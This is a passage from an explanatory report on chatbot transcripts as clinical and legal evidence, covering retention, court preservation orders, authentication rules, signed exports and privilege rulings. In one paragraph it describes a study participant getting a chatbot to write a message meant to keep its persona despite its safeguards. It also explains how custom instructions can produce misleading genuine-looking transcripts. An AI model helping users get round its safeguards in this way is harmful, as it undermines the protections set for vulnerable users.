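CDT designed the program for people switching chatbots, who may well want to leave their health conversations behind. A patient preparing a file for a psychiatrist would instead use the same flags to keep the conversations about health and remove the recipes and work emails. The program relies on keywords and simple patterns, so it could miss a question about not waking up. It also requires the user to install the programming language Python and go through conversations one by one, which would be hard for someone who has barely slept for seven weeks. CDT describes it as a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act.

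### Shared links in search results

A shared link avoids both the wait and the awkward format, but in 2025 some ChatGPT users found that it could also make a conversation public. When they created a link, OpenAI gave them the option to tick a box that let search engines find the chat. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that a Google search limited to ChatGPT's shared-link address returned thousands of conversations, some about users' mental health.

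The users had created the links and ticked the box themselves, and nobody had broken into OpenAI's systems. Some users had probably thought they were only sending a page to a friend. On July 31, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, announced that the company was removing the option because it gave people too many opportunities to accidentally share things. OpenAI also worked to have the pages removed from search results.

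Neither step could recover copies that other people had already saved. The change also left ordinary shared links in place, so a patient who has sent one to a clinic should delete it once the clinician has read the page.

### When a court stops a company from deleting

A legal duty to preserve evidence overrides a company's retention policy. It can require the company to keep text it has promised to delete, even when the people who wrote the text have no connection to the case.

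In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including what it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and they argued that users' conversations might contain evidence of copying. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the order an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy commitments to users.

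If the man had deleted his worst conversation that June, it would have disappeared from his screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate system. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. People who typed about their health on personal accounts therefore could not have those conversations fully erased, while many large organisations still could.

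OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. In October, the company said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. It said it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could access the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

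The order preserved records without making them available to the people who wrote them. An American patient who deleted a conversation in June 2025 could not have recovered it through an export that November, even if OpenAI still had the text. A lawyer might have asked a court for it, but that would have been slow and expensive for a patient who only wanted to help a psychiatrist work out when a low mood began.

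A court can order a company to hand over records as well as keep them. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused in early December. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that the company had not shown how the order put users' privacy at risk, given that identifying details would be removed and a protective order limited who could see the conversations and what they could do with them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

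How well removing identifying details protects a patient depends on what he typed. Software can take out a name, an address and an account number. It has more trouble disguising a man who mentions his brother's death in April, his sister's divorce and a dispute with a particular employer, since anyone who knows him could identify him from the combination. *DelusionEval* released only short passages for this reason. For long conversations about someone's life, limiting who may read them probably protects the person more than removing names does.

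### Short retention and later need

Suppose the man feels better in July and deletes all his conversations. A hacker who breaks into his account won't find them, and neither will a partner who picks up his phone. Once OpenAI has erased its copies, an opposing lawyer can't get them from the company either. These are good reasons to delete, and a company that made deletion difficult would harm many of its users.

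In January his low mood returns. His psychiatrist wants to know how the last episode started, and he remembers it no better than he did at their first appointment. If he also now believes that the chatbot made him worse, the deleted conversations were the best evidence of what it told him. Asking it the same questions again will not reproduce the old replies. Deletion also removes evidence that could be used against the company in such a dispute, which gives companies their own reason to prefer short retention.

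The patient could keep his own copy, but that moves the risk to his computer or phone. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, by Lena Slachmuijlder, gives the example of people in conflict zones, who could be in danger at a checkpoint if they carry a readable record of everything they have told an AI. The record can be similarly dangerous at home for someone with a controlling partner. Tech and Social Cohesion therefore recommends that companies let people select and redact what they export, and let them choose an assistant that remembers nothing.

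The study of five chatbots proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, which would keep those chats out of training and advertising and away from most company staff. Longer retention would then be less worrying, because fewer people could read the stored chats. Sealed Mode would not by itself stop a court from obtaining them.

Some of the conflict comes from how companies designed deletion, and they could reduce it without keeping anything longer. OpenAI and Anthropic take up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, and for part of that time they could let the user restore it, as many email services do. Google could warn Gemini users a month before the 18-month limit removes their chats and offer to export them. An undo option would be dangerous for someone hiding messages from a person who can get into the account, so users would also need a way to delete a conversation immediately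 and permanently.

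## Whether a transcript can be shown to be genuine and complete

Suppose the man keeps his export and later sues his employer over the debts and the sleeplessness. The file contains a message from the spring saying he has begun to feel low. The employer's lawyer says he could have typed that line last week. She is right, because nothing in the export would show that he had added it.

She is questioning the record's integrity, or whether anyone has changed it. A reader could also question its origin (whether the named service produced it), its completeness (whether anything relevant is missing) and its truth (whether what the user typed was true). A record can pass any one of these four tests and fail the others, as these invented examples show.

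| Record | Origin | Integrity | Completeness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His real export, after he softened some messages and cut the worst week. In the rest, he had lied to ChatGPT about his drinking. | Yes | No | No | No |
| One night's conversation that he invented in a word processor and hashed the same day. The file still matches the hash. | No | Yes | No | No |
| All seven weeks, which he retyped from the screen while tidying his grammar. He had lied about his drinking throughout. | No | No | Yes | No |
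| A card on which he wrote, from memory and in new words, one accurate thing he had told ChatGPT about his sleep. | No | No | No | Yes |

The psychiatrist cares most about whether the man's statements are true, which no technical check can establish. Even if OpenAI could prove that he wrote "I haven't had a drink" at 3:12 one morning, he might still have been drunk. In a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice, whether the words are true may hardly matter, because the dispute is about whether the chatbot gave the advice and what led up to it. The company also can't show who typed a message by linking it to the man's account, since his sister may have been using his phone.

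### Altered records and misleading originals

Anyone can fake a screenshot in about a minute. Most web browsers include a developer tool that can change the text on a page, and a screenshot of the edited page looks like any other. Pasted text is even easier to change. Editing an export takes more care because the times and message identifiers have to stay consistent, but a language model could do that or write seven weeks of plausible conversation from scratch.

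A shared link is harder for the user to fake, since the recipient opens it on the company's own website. But such links often display data that the company can still change, according to *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for chat records that reveal tampering.

A user can also create a misleading record without altering the transcript. The man could write a custom instruction telling ChatGPT to say that his employer broke the law whenever he mentions work. He could then ask about his missed wages and send his lawyer the link. She would see a genuine ChatGPT conversation but not the custom instruction.

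People also do this without meaning to deceive anyone. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it. Someone who read only a later page of one of those conversations might blame the chatbot for a way of talking that the user had requested. Shah and Morrin could not rule out a similar request in a chat they never saw.

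The logs in that study had no signatures, so the researchers relied on other evidence. Journalists who referred some of the participants had investigated and corroborated the events in those participants' logs, and many participants gave interviews that matched what they had typed. Courts mostly authenticate digital records the same way, by comparing them with testimony and other evidence.

### How US courts authenticate a transcript

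Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it says it is. The jury can still decide that the item is fake. The man could meet this standard by testifying that he wrote the messages and that the printout matches what he saw. If his employer wanted to use the messages against him, it could point to the email address on the account and to details in them that few other people knew, such as when his brother died.

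Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also authenticate a record by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system gives an accurate result. For a transcript, "accurate" should mean that the stored text matches what the user and the chatbot wrote, but it could easily be misread to mean that the chatbot's advice was correct. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay based on federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses the criticism that this provision confuses authenticity with reliability. An October 2025 memo to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules cautioned that abolishing the provision could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

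Rule 902 lets a party use a written certificate instead of a live witness. Under 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results. An OpenAI employee could certify a copy of the man's chats from the company's servers, which would be strong evidence of where the chats came from and that they had not been altered. The man probably would not qualify, because he does not know how OpenAI's systems work.

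Under 902(14), a qualified person certifies that a copy of data matches the original, usually because the two have the same hash. A forensic examiner could copy the export from the man's laptop, hash both files and certify the match. But the hashes would still match if the man had rewritten the export the day before the examiner copied it. The certificate proves only that nobody changed the copy after the examiner made it.

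The man's lawyer can close most of this gap at little expense. He requests the export in her office and downloads it there while a paralegal watches. The paralegal immediately hashes the file and stores a copy, and can later testify that the file came straight from OpenAI's website. The download link may take days to arrive, so the man will probably need to visit twice.

Both kinds of certificate require reasonable notice to the other side, which can inspect the record and still object on other grounds. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Jesse Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, quotes an earlier committee note that certifying computer output "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

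Rule 106 deals with completeness. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require it to introduce at the same time any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness belongs with it. Suppose the man sues OpenAI and his lawyer shows the jury only the breathing exercise ChatGPT suggested when he asked whether anyone would mind if he did not wake up. OpenAI could insist that the jury also see the crisis line number on the branch he had abandoned. A court might question whether a chatbot's reply is a "statement", since the hearsay rules define a statement as something a person asserts, but judges also have a general power to control how parties present evidence. A more serious limit is that a lawyer can ask only for passages she knows about, and the rule cannot recover a temporary chat the company has erased.

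The hearsay rule may limit the use of even an authentic and complete transcript, because it restricts using out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. If the man offers his own messages as proof that he was unwell, an exception for a person's condition at the time should cover "I feel awful tonight". The same exception generally excludes memories, so it may not cover "I have felt awful since March". The rule would not stop his employer from using his messages against him, because a party's own words are not hearsay when the other side offers them. Furman writes that the rule probably does not apply to AI output, such as the chatbot's replies, since nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

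### Whether the proposed AI rules would reach transcripts

The committee has studied AI evidence for three years and has two draft rules, neither in force. Draft Rule 707 covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, ordinarily by calling an expert to explain the system. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025, rewrote it after a mixed response, and decided in May 2026 not to advance it yet. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away.

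Rule 707 would not affect most uses of a transcript. If a lawyer offers ChatGPT's reply to show what the man read that night, the jury does not need to believe the reply. The rule would matter if she offered "this sounds like major depression" as proof that he had major depression. It would probably also apply if she used software to analyze all 4,000 messages and gave the jury the software's conclusion about when his illness began.

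Draft Rule 901(c) covers deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The side offering the item would then have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The draft's definition of generative AI includes systems that create text, so the rule would cover a conversation that a language model invented. It would not cover a screenshot that the man doctored in his browser or a conversation he made up himself, because neither forgery used generative AI. The higher standard would not apply to a real transcript just because a chatbot wrote half of it.

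If the employer produced evidence of an AI forgery, the man's testimony would ordinarily not be enough to authenticate the transcript. According to the draft's explanatory note, this is because a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. That makes sense for a video of someone else but is less persuasive for messages the witness says he typed himself.

The employer's lawyer would need more than the claim that the patient could have typed the line last week. The note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

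The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has prepared Rule 901(c) but not approved it. Furman explains that the members saw no present need for the rule, partly because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes, but want it ready in case that changes. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure excludes fakes that nobody challenged.

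The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether either rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the legal advocacy group LCJ. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Lawyers who want to use a transcript will probably have to rely on the existing rules for at least several years.

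### What investigators can recover from a device

An export is rarely the only evidence of a conversation, because the computer or phone the man typed on may also hold traces of it. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) tested what an investigator could extract from OpenAI's desktop program with widely available tools, including Autopsy and FTK Imager for examining and copying disks, Magnet RAM Capture for saving a computer's working memory, and Wireshark for recording network traffic. The researchers examined the program's cache (files it keeps for quick access), chat logs and metadata, and recovered evidence of the chat history and of how the user had interacted with the program.

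Such traces are most useful for checking another copy. If the man had rewritten a line in his export, his laptop might still hold the original wording. They can also tie a conversation to a particular machine, which helps when someone denies having written it. They can't reliably show that a transcript is complete, because programs routinely overwrite their caches. The study covers only one program on one operating system. An update could change where that program stores its data, and people who use ChatGPT on a phone or in a browser leave different traces.

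A forensic search is also far more intrusive than an export. An examiner who copies the whole disk gets the man's photographs, emails and bank statements along with his chats. That may be justified in a serious criminal case, but it would be excessive if a psychiatrist only wants to know when a low mood began.

Xing and colleagues argue that courts currently depend on the company's own logs and on people's admissions. They cite *United States v. Rinderknecht*, a criminal case in which an affidavit cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent. They also discuss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, lawsuits that followed the suicides of two teenagers. None of the records in these three cases came with a cryptographic guarantee.

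### How a signed export could work

A company could include such a guarantee in the export itself. The following design uses standard cryptographic methods:

1. For each message, the company generates a random number called a salt. It then hashes the salt together with the message, its sender and its time.
2. The company joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It pairs up the results and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree, and a change to any message changes the root.
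3. The company adds the date and signs the root with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the company can create it.
4. The user receives the messages, their salts and the signed root.

Suppose one of the man's conversations has eight messages. In message 3, he writes that he has felt low all week. The other seven are about his sister's divorce, so he wants to release only message 3. He sends the psychiatrist that message with its salt and the signed root. He also sends three neighbouring hashes: the hash of message 4, the combined hash of messages 1 and 2, and the combined hash of messages 5 to 8.

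Real hashes are long strings of characters, so this example uses two-digit numbers. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The hashes of the eight messages are 14, 52, 27, 81, 60, 39, 75 and 08, and the company has signed a root of 44. The psychiatrist's software checks message 3 as follows.

| What the software combines | Calculation | Result |
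|---|---|---|
| Message 3 and its salt | Hash | 27 |
| Message 3 (27) with message 4 (81) | 81 + 567 = 648 | 48 |
| Messages 1 and 2 (06) with messages 3 and 4 (48) | 18 + 336 = 354 | 54 |
| Messages 1 to 4 (54) with messages 5 to 8 (26) | 162 + 182 = 344 | 44 |

The result matches the signed root. If the man had changed a word and the hash of message 3 had become 91, the next three results would have been 40, 98 and 76, and the check would have failed. With hashes this short, a forger could soon find a different message that gives 44, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a full-length modern hash. The proof stays short even for long records, since releasing one message out of 4,000 takes only 12 neighbouring hashes.

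The psychiatrist can now verify that a file the company signed on a certain date contained these exact words, with this sender and time. She has not seen ChatGPT's reply, and she still has to ask the man whether what he wrote was true.

The salt protects the messages he held back. She has the hash of message 4, and without a salt she could guess the message, hash her guess and see whether it matched. Guessing would often work, because many messages are short and some replies are predictable. If ChatGPT used a standard paragraph to give people a crisis line number, anyone with the hash could test whether he had received it. A long random salt makes this impractical if each message has its own. If all eight shared one salt, he would reveal it when he disclosed message 3, and she could use it to test guesses about the others.

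The tree also allows redaction, which an ordinary hash would not. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from logs before Moore and colleagues saw them, which protected the people who had written them. The edited logs would no longer have matched a hash of the original files. With a signed tree, the man can leave out whole messages and the rest will still pass the check. To black out only his sister's name, he would need the company to have hashed smaller pieces, such as single sentences.

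### What a signature would leave out

A valid signature on one conversation does not show that it was the only one. The man could release a calm conversation from Tuesday and withhold a frightening one from Monday. Even if the company signed everything in his account, the file would not include chats he had deleted, expired temporary chats, or conversations on a second account or with another company's chatbot. Custom instructions and saved memories would also be missing unless the company chose to include them.

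The VCT system that Xing and colleagues propose would fill part of this gap. Its root hash covers every conversation in an account, including each branch. When the user deletes a conversation, the company replaces its hash with a dated marker. A full account record could therefore show that a conversation had been deleted and when, but not what it said. A court would find this useful, but the marker might endanger a patient who had deleted a conversation to keep a controlling partner from learning that it existed.

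VCT also treats each question and its reply as a single unit, so a user cannot share one without the other. The eight-message design would benefit from this rule, because without it the man could release a question about dying and hide the crisis line number that followed. Both the user and the company sign the record, because Xing and colleagues assume that either might cheat.

No AI company appears to offer signed exports. Xing and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that existing platforms gave people no reliable way to verify what a model had generated, in what context and when. VCT is only a prototype. In their tests, its main cryptographic operations took a few milliseconds at most, and the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text. Processing time and storage therefore probably do not stop companies from offering something similar.

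A better reason for hesitation is that a signature would prevent the man from credibly calling his export fake if someone stole it and posted it online. Some secure messaging systems are designed not to give outsiders this kind of proof, whereas VCT aims to prevent either side from denying a record later. A company could reduce the danger by signing an export only when the user asks. It could also use a type of signature that convinces only the named recipient, which would suit a psychiatrist but be of little use to a jury.

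### How much proof each use needs

A therapist rarely needs a signed transcript, because her patient has little reason to forge messages about his own insomnia, and she can look at them on his phone and ask him about anything odd. If a date is wrong, she can revise her view at the next appointment. But when she is writing a report for a custody hearing or a disability claim, the patient has a reason to shape the record. She might reasonably ask him to download the export in front of her and tell her about any other accounts or deleted chats.

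A lawyer should take more care from the start, because she cannot know at the first meeting whether the other side will accept the transcript as genuine, and a witnessed download with a hash takes almost no time or money. Most transcripts will probably never need elaborate proof, since the two sides can agree that the messages are genuine and argue about what they mean.

If one side at trial says that the other invented or removed messages, the parties may need the company's certificate, a forensic examination of the device, or both. The man would be in the weakest position if he sued the chatbot company itself, because his opponent would hold the most authoritative copy and employ the person certifying it. If he had downloaded a signed export before the dispute began, he could prove what the chatbot had told him even if the company later produced a different version.

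## Confidentiality, privilege and legal discovery

If the sleepless man can prove that his transcript is genuine, an opponent in a lawsuit can use it against him. Whether the opponent can obtain it depends partly on who promised to keep it secret and whether a court has to respect that promise.

### What protects a chat

Confidentiality is a duty not to reveal what someone has said in private. The psychiatrist owes this duty to the man, and her licensing board can discipline her for breaking it, but a court order can override it. Privilege is stronger because it limits what the court can demand. Where it applies, the man can refuse to disclose what he told her and can usually stop her from testifying about it. A privacy policy is a company's own statement of what it will do with users' data, including any exceptions.

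What the man tells his psychiatrist is normally both confidential and privileged, but what he types to ChatGPT may be protected only by OpenAI's privacy policy. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued a user who sued it had consented to terms under which it may disclose prompts to third parties. Two other users sued in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Users who win such cases may collect damages, but a company's privacy promise cannot stop a judge from ordering disclosure in a different lawsuit.

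### Heppner's 31 documents

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and he later shared the contents with them. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, which his lawyers claimed were privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read the documents.

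Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, if they intend to keep them confidential and do so. Rakoff held that Heppner's documents lacked at least two, and perhaps all, of these elements. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained Claude on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

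Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges harder to judge, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the purpose of talking to them. But they had not told him to use it, so the issue was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Rakoff noted that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and could not do so formally.

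Heppner's claim that the documents were work product also failed. Rakoff followed decisions of the federal appeals court above him, which describe work product as material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel" and aim to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had prepared the documents on his own, and although they influenced his lawyers' later strategy, they did not reveal any strategy the lawyers had when he wrote them.

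Giving the documents to his lawyers did not make them privileged either. Rakoff wrote that unprivileged communications are "not somehow alchemically changed into privileged ones" when shared with counsel. Otherwise, anyone could shield an incriminating document by sending it to a lawyer. Notes that a client writes for a lawyer can be privileged, but Heppner had in effect shown his to Claude first. Rakoff added that Heppner had given up privilege over any information from his lawyers that he typed into Claude. A patient who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to ask what it means could lose privilege over the email in the same way.

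The ruling's strongest point is that Claude is not a lawyer. Its reasoning about confidentiality is weaker, because email providers also process and sometimes disclose people's messages, yet clients routinely email their lawyers without losing privilege. Claude's answer to the prosecutors also reveals little about what Heppner wanted from it months earlier.

Rakoff wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a professional working as the lawyer's agent, whose work the privilege can cover. Shaw (2026), in a commentary also titled *United States v. Heppner*, adds that the result might differ if the chatbot were not open to the public or the company had a stricter privacy policy.

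An appeals court may eventually answer some of these questions. A jury convicted Heppner in May 2026. *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in October he changed lawyers and the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and that he plans to appeal. He may not challenge the privilege ruling. Even if he does, the appeals court could avoid the issue by finding that the documents made no difference to the verdict. Rakoff suggested the documents could be problematic if prosecutors used them at trial, according to Law360's *USA v. Heppner*.

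### Judges who protected chatbot conversations

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing a company without a lawyer, and the company wanted everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti denied the request. The federal rule for civil cases protects material that either a party or a lawyer prepares for litigation, so Warner could claim work product protection herself.

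The company argued that she had given up this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a person waives work-product protection by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, and that chatbots "are tools, not persons". He also held that the material was irrelevant or, at best, not worth the trouble of producing. The company had also filed its request too late, so the work-product ruling was only one of several reasons for the result.

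Other judges have since developed Patti's reasoning.

| Case | Who used the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | A criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No protection |
| *Warner* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Morgan* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the AI tool |
| *Tate Group* | A businessman with lawyers, on his own initiative | Most of the chats protected |
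| *Assini* | A defendant without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |

Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave the fullest response to Rakoff in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, an employment discrimination case in Colorado. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted separately from his lawyers. That separation doesn't exist for people who represent themselves, because they are both party and advocate. She also doubted that using a chatbot forfeits all privacy, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited theirs. In her view, chatbot conversations may deserve more protection than email, because companies design chatbots to simulate empathy and invite candid disclosure.

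*Tate Group* went further by protecting a man who had lawyers. Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read his ChatGPT conversations in private before ruling, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* attributes the ruling to Texas's work-product rule, which is broader than the federal one and covers a party's own mental impressions in anticipation of litigation. Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* cautions that *Morgan* does not settle what happens in federal civil cases when someone with a lawyer uses AI on their own, though the wording of the federal rule supports protection.

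None of these decisions binds courts elsewhere. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counted at least eight opinions in roughly four months of 2026, all from trial courts. No appeals court had reviewed any of them when the firm wrote.

The decisions also offer little protection to a patient whose conversations had nothing to do with a lawsuit. Warner and the others had used chatbots to prepare their cases. The sleepless man used one because he could not sleep, and he typed about caffeine, debts and not waking up. Dominguez Braswell cites earlier cases in which judges treated diaries as work product, but that protection covers material prepared with litigation in mind, so an ordinary diary would not qualify. If the man later asks ChatGPT how to sue someone, a judge who follows *Morgan* might protect that conversation but order him to hand over all the earlier ones.

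### Why a therapist's privilege may not cover the transcript

The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for therapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, had shot and killed a man, and his family sued her. After the shooting, she had about 50 counselling sessions with a licensed social worker, and the family's lawyers wanted the notes. When Redmond and the social worker refused to provide them, the trial judge told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavourable to her. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

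The Supreme Court held that the notes were privileged. It reasoned that therapy depends on patients speaking freely and that the mere possibility of disclosure could stop them. It also thought courts would lose little evidence, because without the privilege many patients would never make the damaging statements. The Court refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence against privacy case by case, because patients could not then know in advance whether their words would be protected.

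The privilege covers confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist in the course of diagnosis or treatment. ChatGPT has no licence, so the man's messages to it almost certainly fall outside *Jaffee*. If he tells his psychiatrist about those messages, the privilege should cover what he says to her and her notes on it. But the messages themselves existed before the appointment, and he still has them on his phone.

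Courts have long treated documents given to lawyers this way. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court explained that if a court could have obtained existing papers from the client, it can obtain them from the lawyer too. By the same logic, an opponent could demand the man's original messages from him, even if his treatment is privileged. The copy in the psychiatrist's file is a harder case because he gave it to her in confidence for treatment, and his choice of pages may reveal something he wanted to tell her. A court could plausibly protect that copy and still order him to produce the same messages from his phone.

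None of the rulings that Baker Donelson describes concerned a transcript a patient had shown to a therapist, so the argument has to rely on analogy. Patients would have a better claim if the therapist had asked for the conversations in advance. A diary a therapist assigns as part of treatment resembles notes a client writes for a lawyer, and a chatbot that a hospital supplies to its patients might count as the therapist's assistant. Rakoff's remark about counsel directing the use of Claude supports this by analogy. The claim is weaker if the therapist asks for the messages after the patient has written them, because the request cannot change why the patient wrote them.

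The patient can waive the *Jaffee* privilege, and the Court suggested that it might have to give way when only a therapist's disclosure could prevent serious harm. Lower courts have disagreed about whether that remark lets a therapist testify in court or only warn someone.

The exception most likely to affect an ordinary patient applies when he makes his mental state part of a lawsuit. If he seeks damages for depression, it would be unfair to let him describe it to the jury while hiding what he told his psychiatrist about its causes. Some federal judges hold that any claim for emotional distress opens the therapy records. Others keep them closed if the plaintiff claims only the ordinary distress anyone would feel and does not rely on a diagnosis or the therapist's evidence. In *In re Sims* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York protected the psychiatric records of a prisoner who had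 alleged an assault by guards but had given up any claim for more than ordinary distress. State courts apply their own versions of the exception.

The man's transcript may therefore be easier to obtain than his therapy notes. In a court that follows *Sims*, a plaintiff who claims only ordinary distress can often withhold therapy notes, but the man's chats are not privileged. To withhold them, he would have to argue that they are irrelevant or that the request is excessive.

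### One patient's injury claim

Suppose a delivery van hits the man's car in August. He hurts his neck and later sues the delivery company for the injury and for insomnia and depression he says the crash caused. The company's lawyer suspects he was already unwell, which his messages from the spring would prove.

He may create more evidence on the night of the crash. Shaken and unable to sleep, he asks ChatGPT to help him write an account of it and mentions that he was tired and might have braked late. The Texas Lawbook describes a similar scenario in which a business owner writes an account with an AI system after an accident and admits this during sworn questioning before trial. The document then becomes key evidence for the other side. The man could argue that his account is work product because he already expected a lawsuit, but that argument would be difficult to make if he had written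 it for his insurer or just to calm down.

In discovery, the company can ask him for documents he has or can readily obtain, including his ChatGPT history, because he can export it. The company's lawyer first demands every conversation he has ever had with an AI system. Under the federal rules, which many states' rules resemble, the company can obtain unprivileged material only if it is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers how much money and what issues are at stake, how important the material is, who can get it most easily, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

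The man's lawyer should object that the request covers recipes, work emails and years of unrelated questions. She has a weaker objection to producing messages about his sleep and mood in the months before the crash, since he says the crash caused his problems with both. Messages about his debts and his brother's death may also be relevant, because the company can argue that these events explain his depression. Producing the messages would take little work, since a computer can search all 4,000 in seconds, so her better argument is that the request is intrusive. She could offer only the conversations about his health from March onwards.

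If they cannot agree, the judge can read the disputed pages in private and decide which ones the company may see. The man can also limit the request by leaving out the distress claim. If he sues only for his neck injury and the damage to his car, most of what he wrote about his mood becomes irrelevant. He should discuss this with his lawyer before filing, because keeping those conversations private may be worth more to him than the distress claim.

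The company could try to get the chats from OpenAI instead. In *Assini v Hayward*, a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for an opponent's prompts and uploads, and ChatGPT's replies. Judge Rhonda Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena because she found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive. Her decision concerned litigation preparation, so it might not protect messages about insomnia. But a judge might ask why the company needed to get the conversations from OpenAI when the man could export them himself. OpenAI could also object under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that generally bars email providers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, though it is unsettled how the law applies to chatbots.

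Before handing anything over, the man's lawyer can seek a protective order like the one covering the ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case. She might ask that only the company's lawyers and experts see the messages, and that they destroy their copies after the case. She should also ask for a rule on AI tools, since a paralegal at the other firm might otherwise paste seven weeks of his messages into a consumer chatbot for a summary. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell allowed AI use on confidential material only if the provider had agreed not to train on the material or disclose it, and to delete it on request. But a protective order does not usually keep messages secret once lawyers read them aloud at a public trial.

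If his psychiatrist testifies as an expert and used AI to summarise his messages, the company may be able to obtain her prompts. Baker Donelson describes *Conservation Law Foundation, Inc. v. Shell Oil Co.*, in which a judge ordered the disclosure of an expert's AI prompts because they were part of her method. The psychiatrist would be safer using a method she can explain in court, such as reading every message from a defined set of dates.

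### Deleting chats before a lawsuit

In September, before he has filed anything, the man rereads the conversation from his worst night, feels ashamed and deletes it. The duty to preserve evidence begins when a person reasonably expects litigation. That may have been the night of the crash, and it was certainly no later than when he asked a lawyer about suing. He has probably never heard of this duty, so his lawyer should explain it at their first meeting.

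When a patient who is suing a company has deleted an AI conversation, the federal rule on lost electronic evidence requires the judge to consider first whether the patient should have kept it and failed to take reasonable steps to do so. If another copy can replace it, the rule's penalties do not apply. If it is gone and the loss has harmed the company's case, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the company tell the jury about the deletion. The judge can impose the most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the conversation was unfavourable to the patient or dismissing the case, only if there is proof that the patient meant to deprive the company of the evidence.

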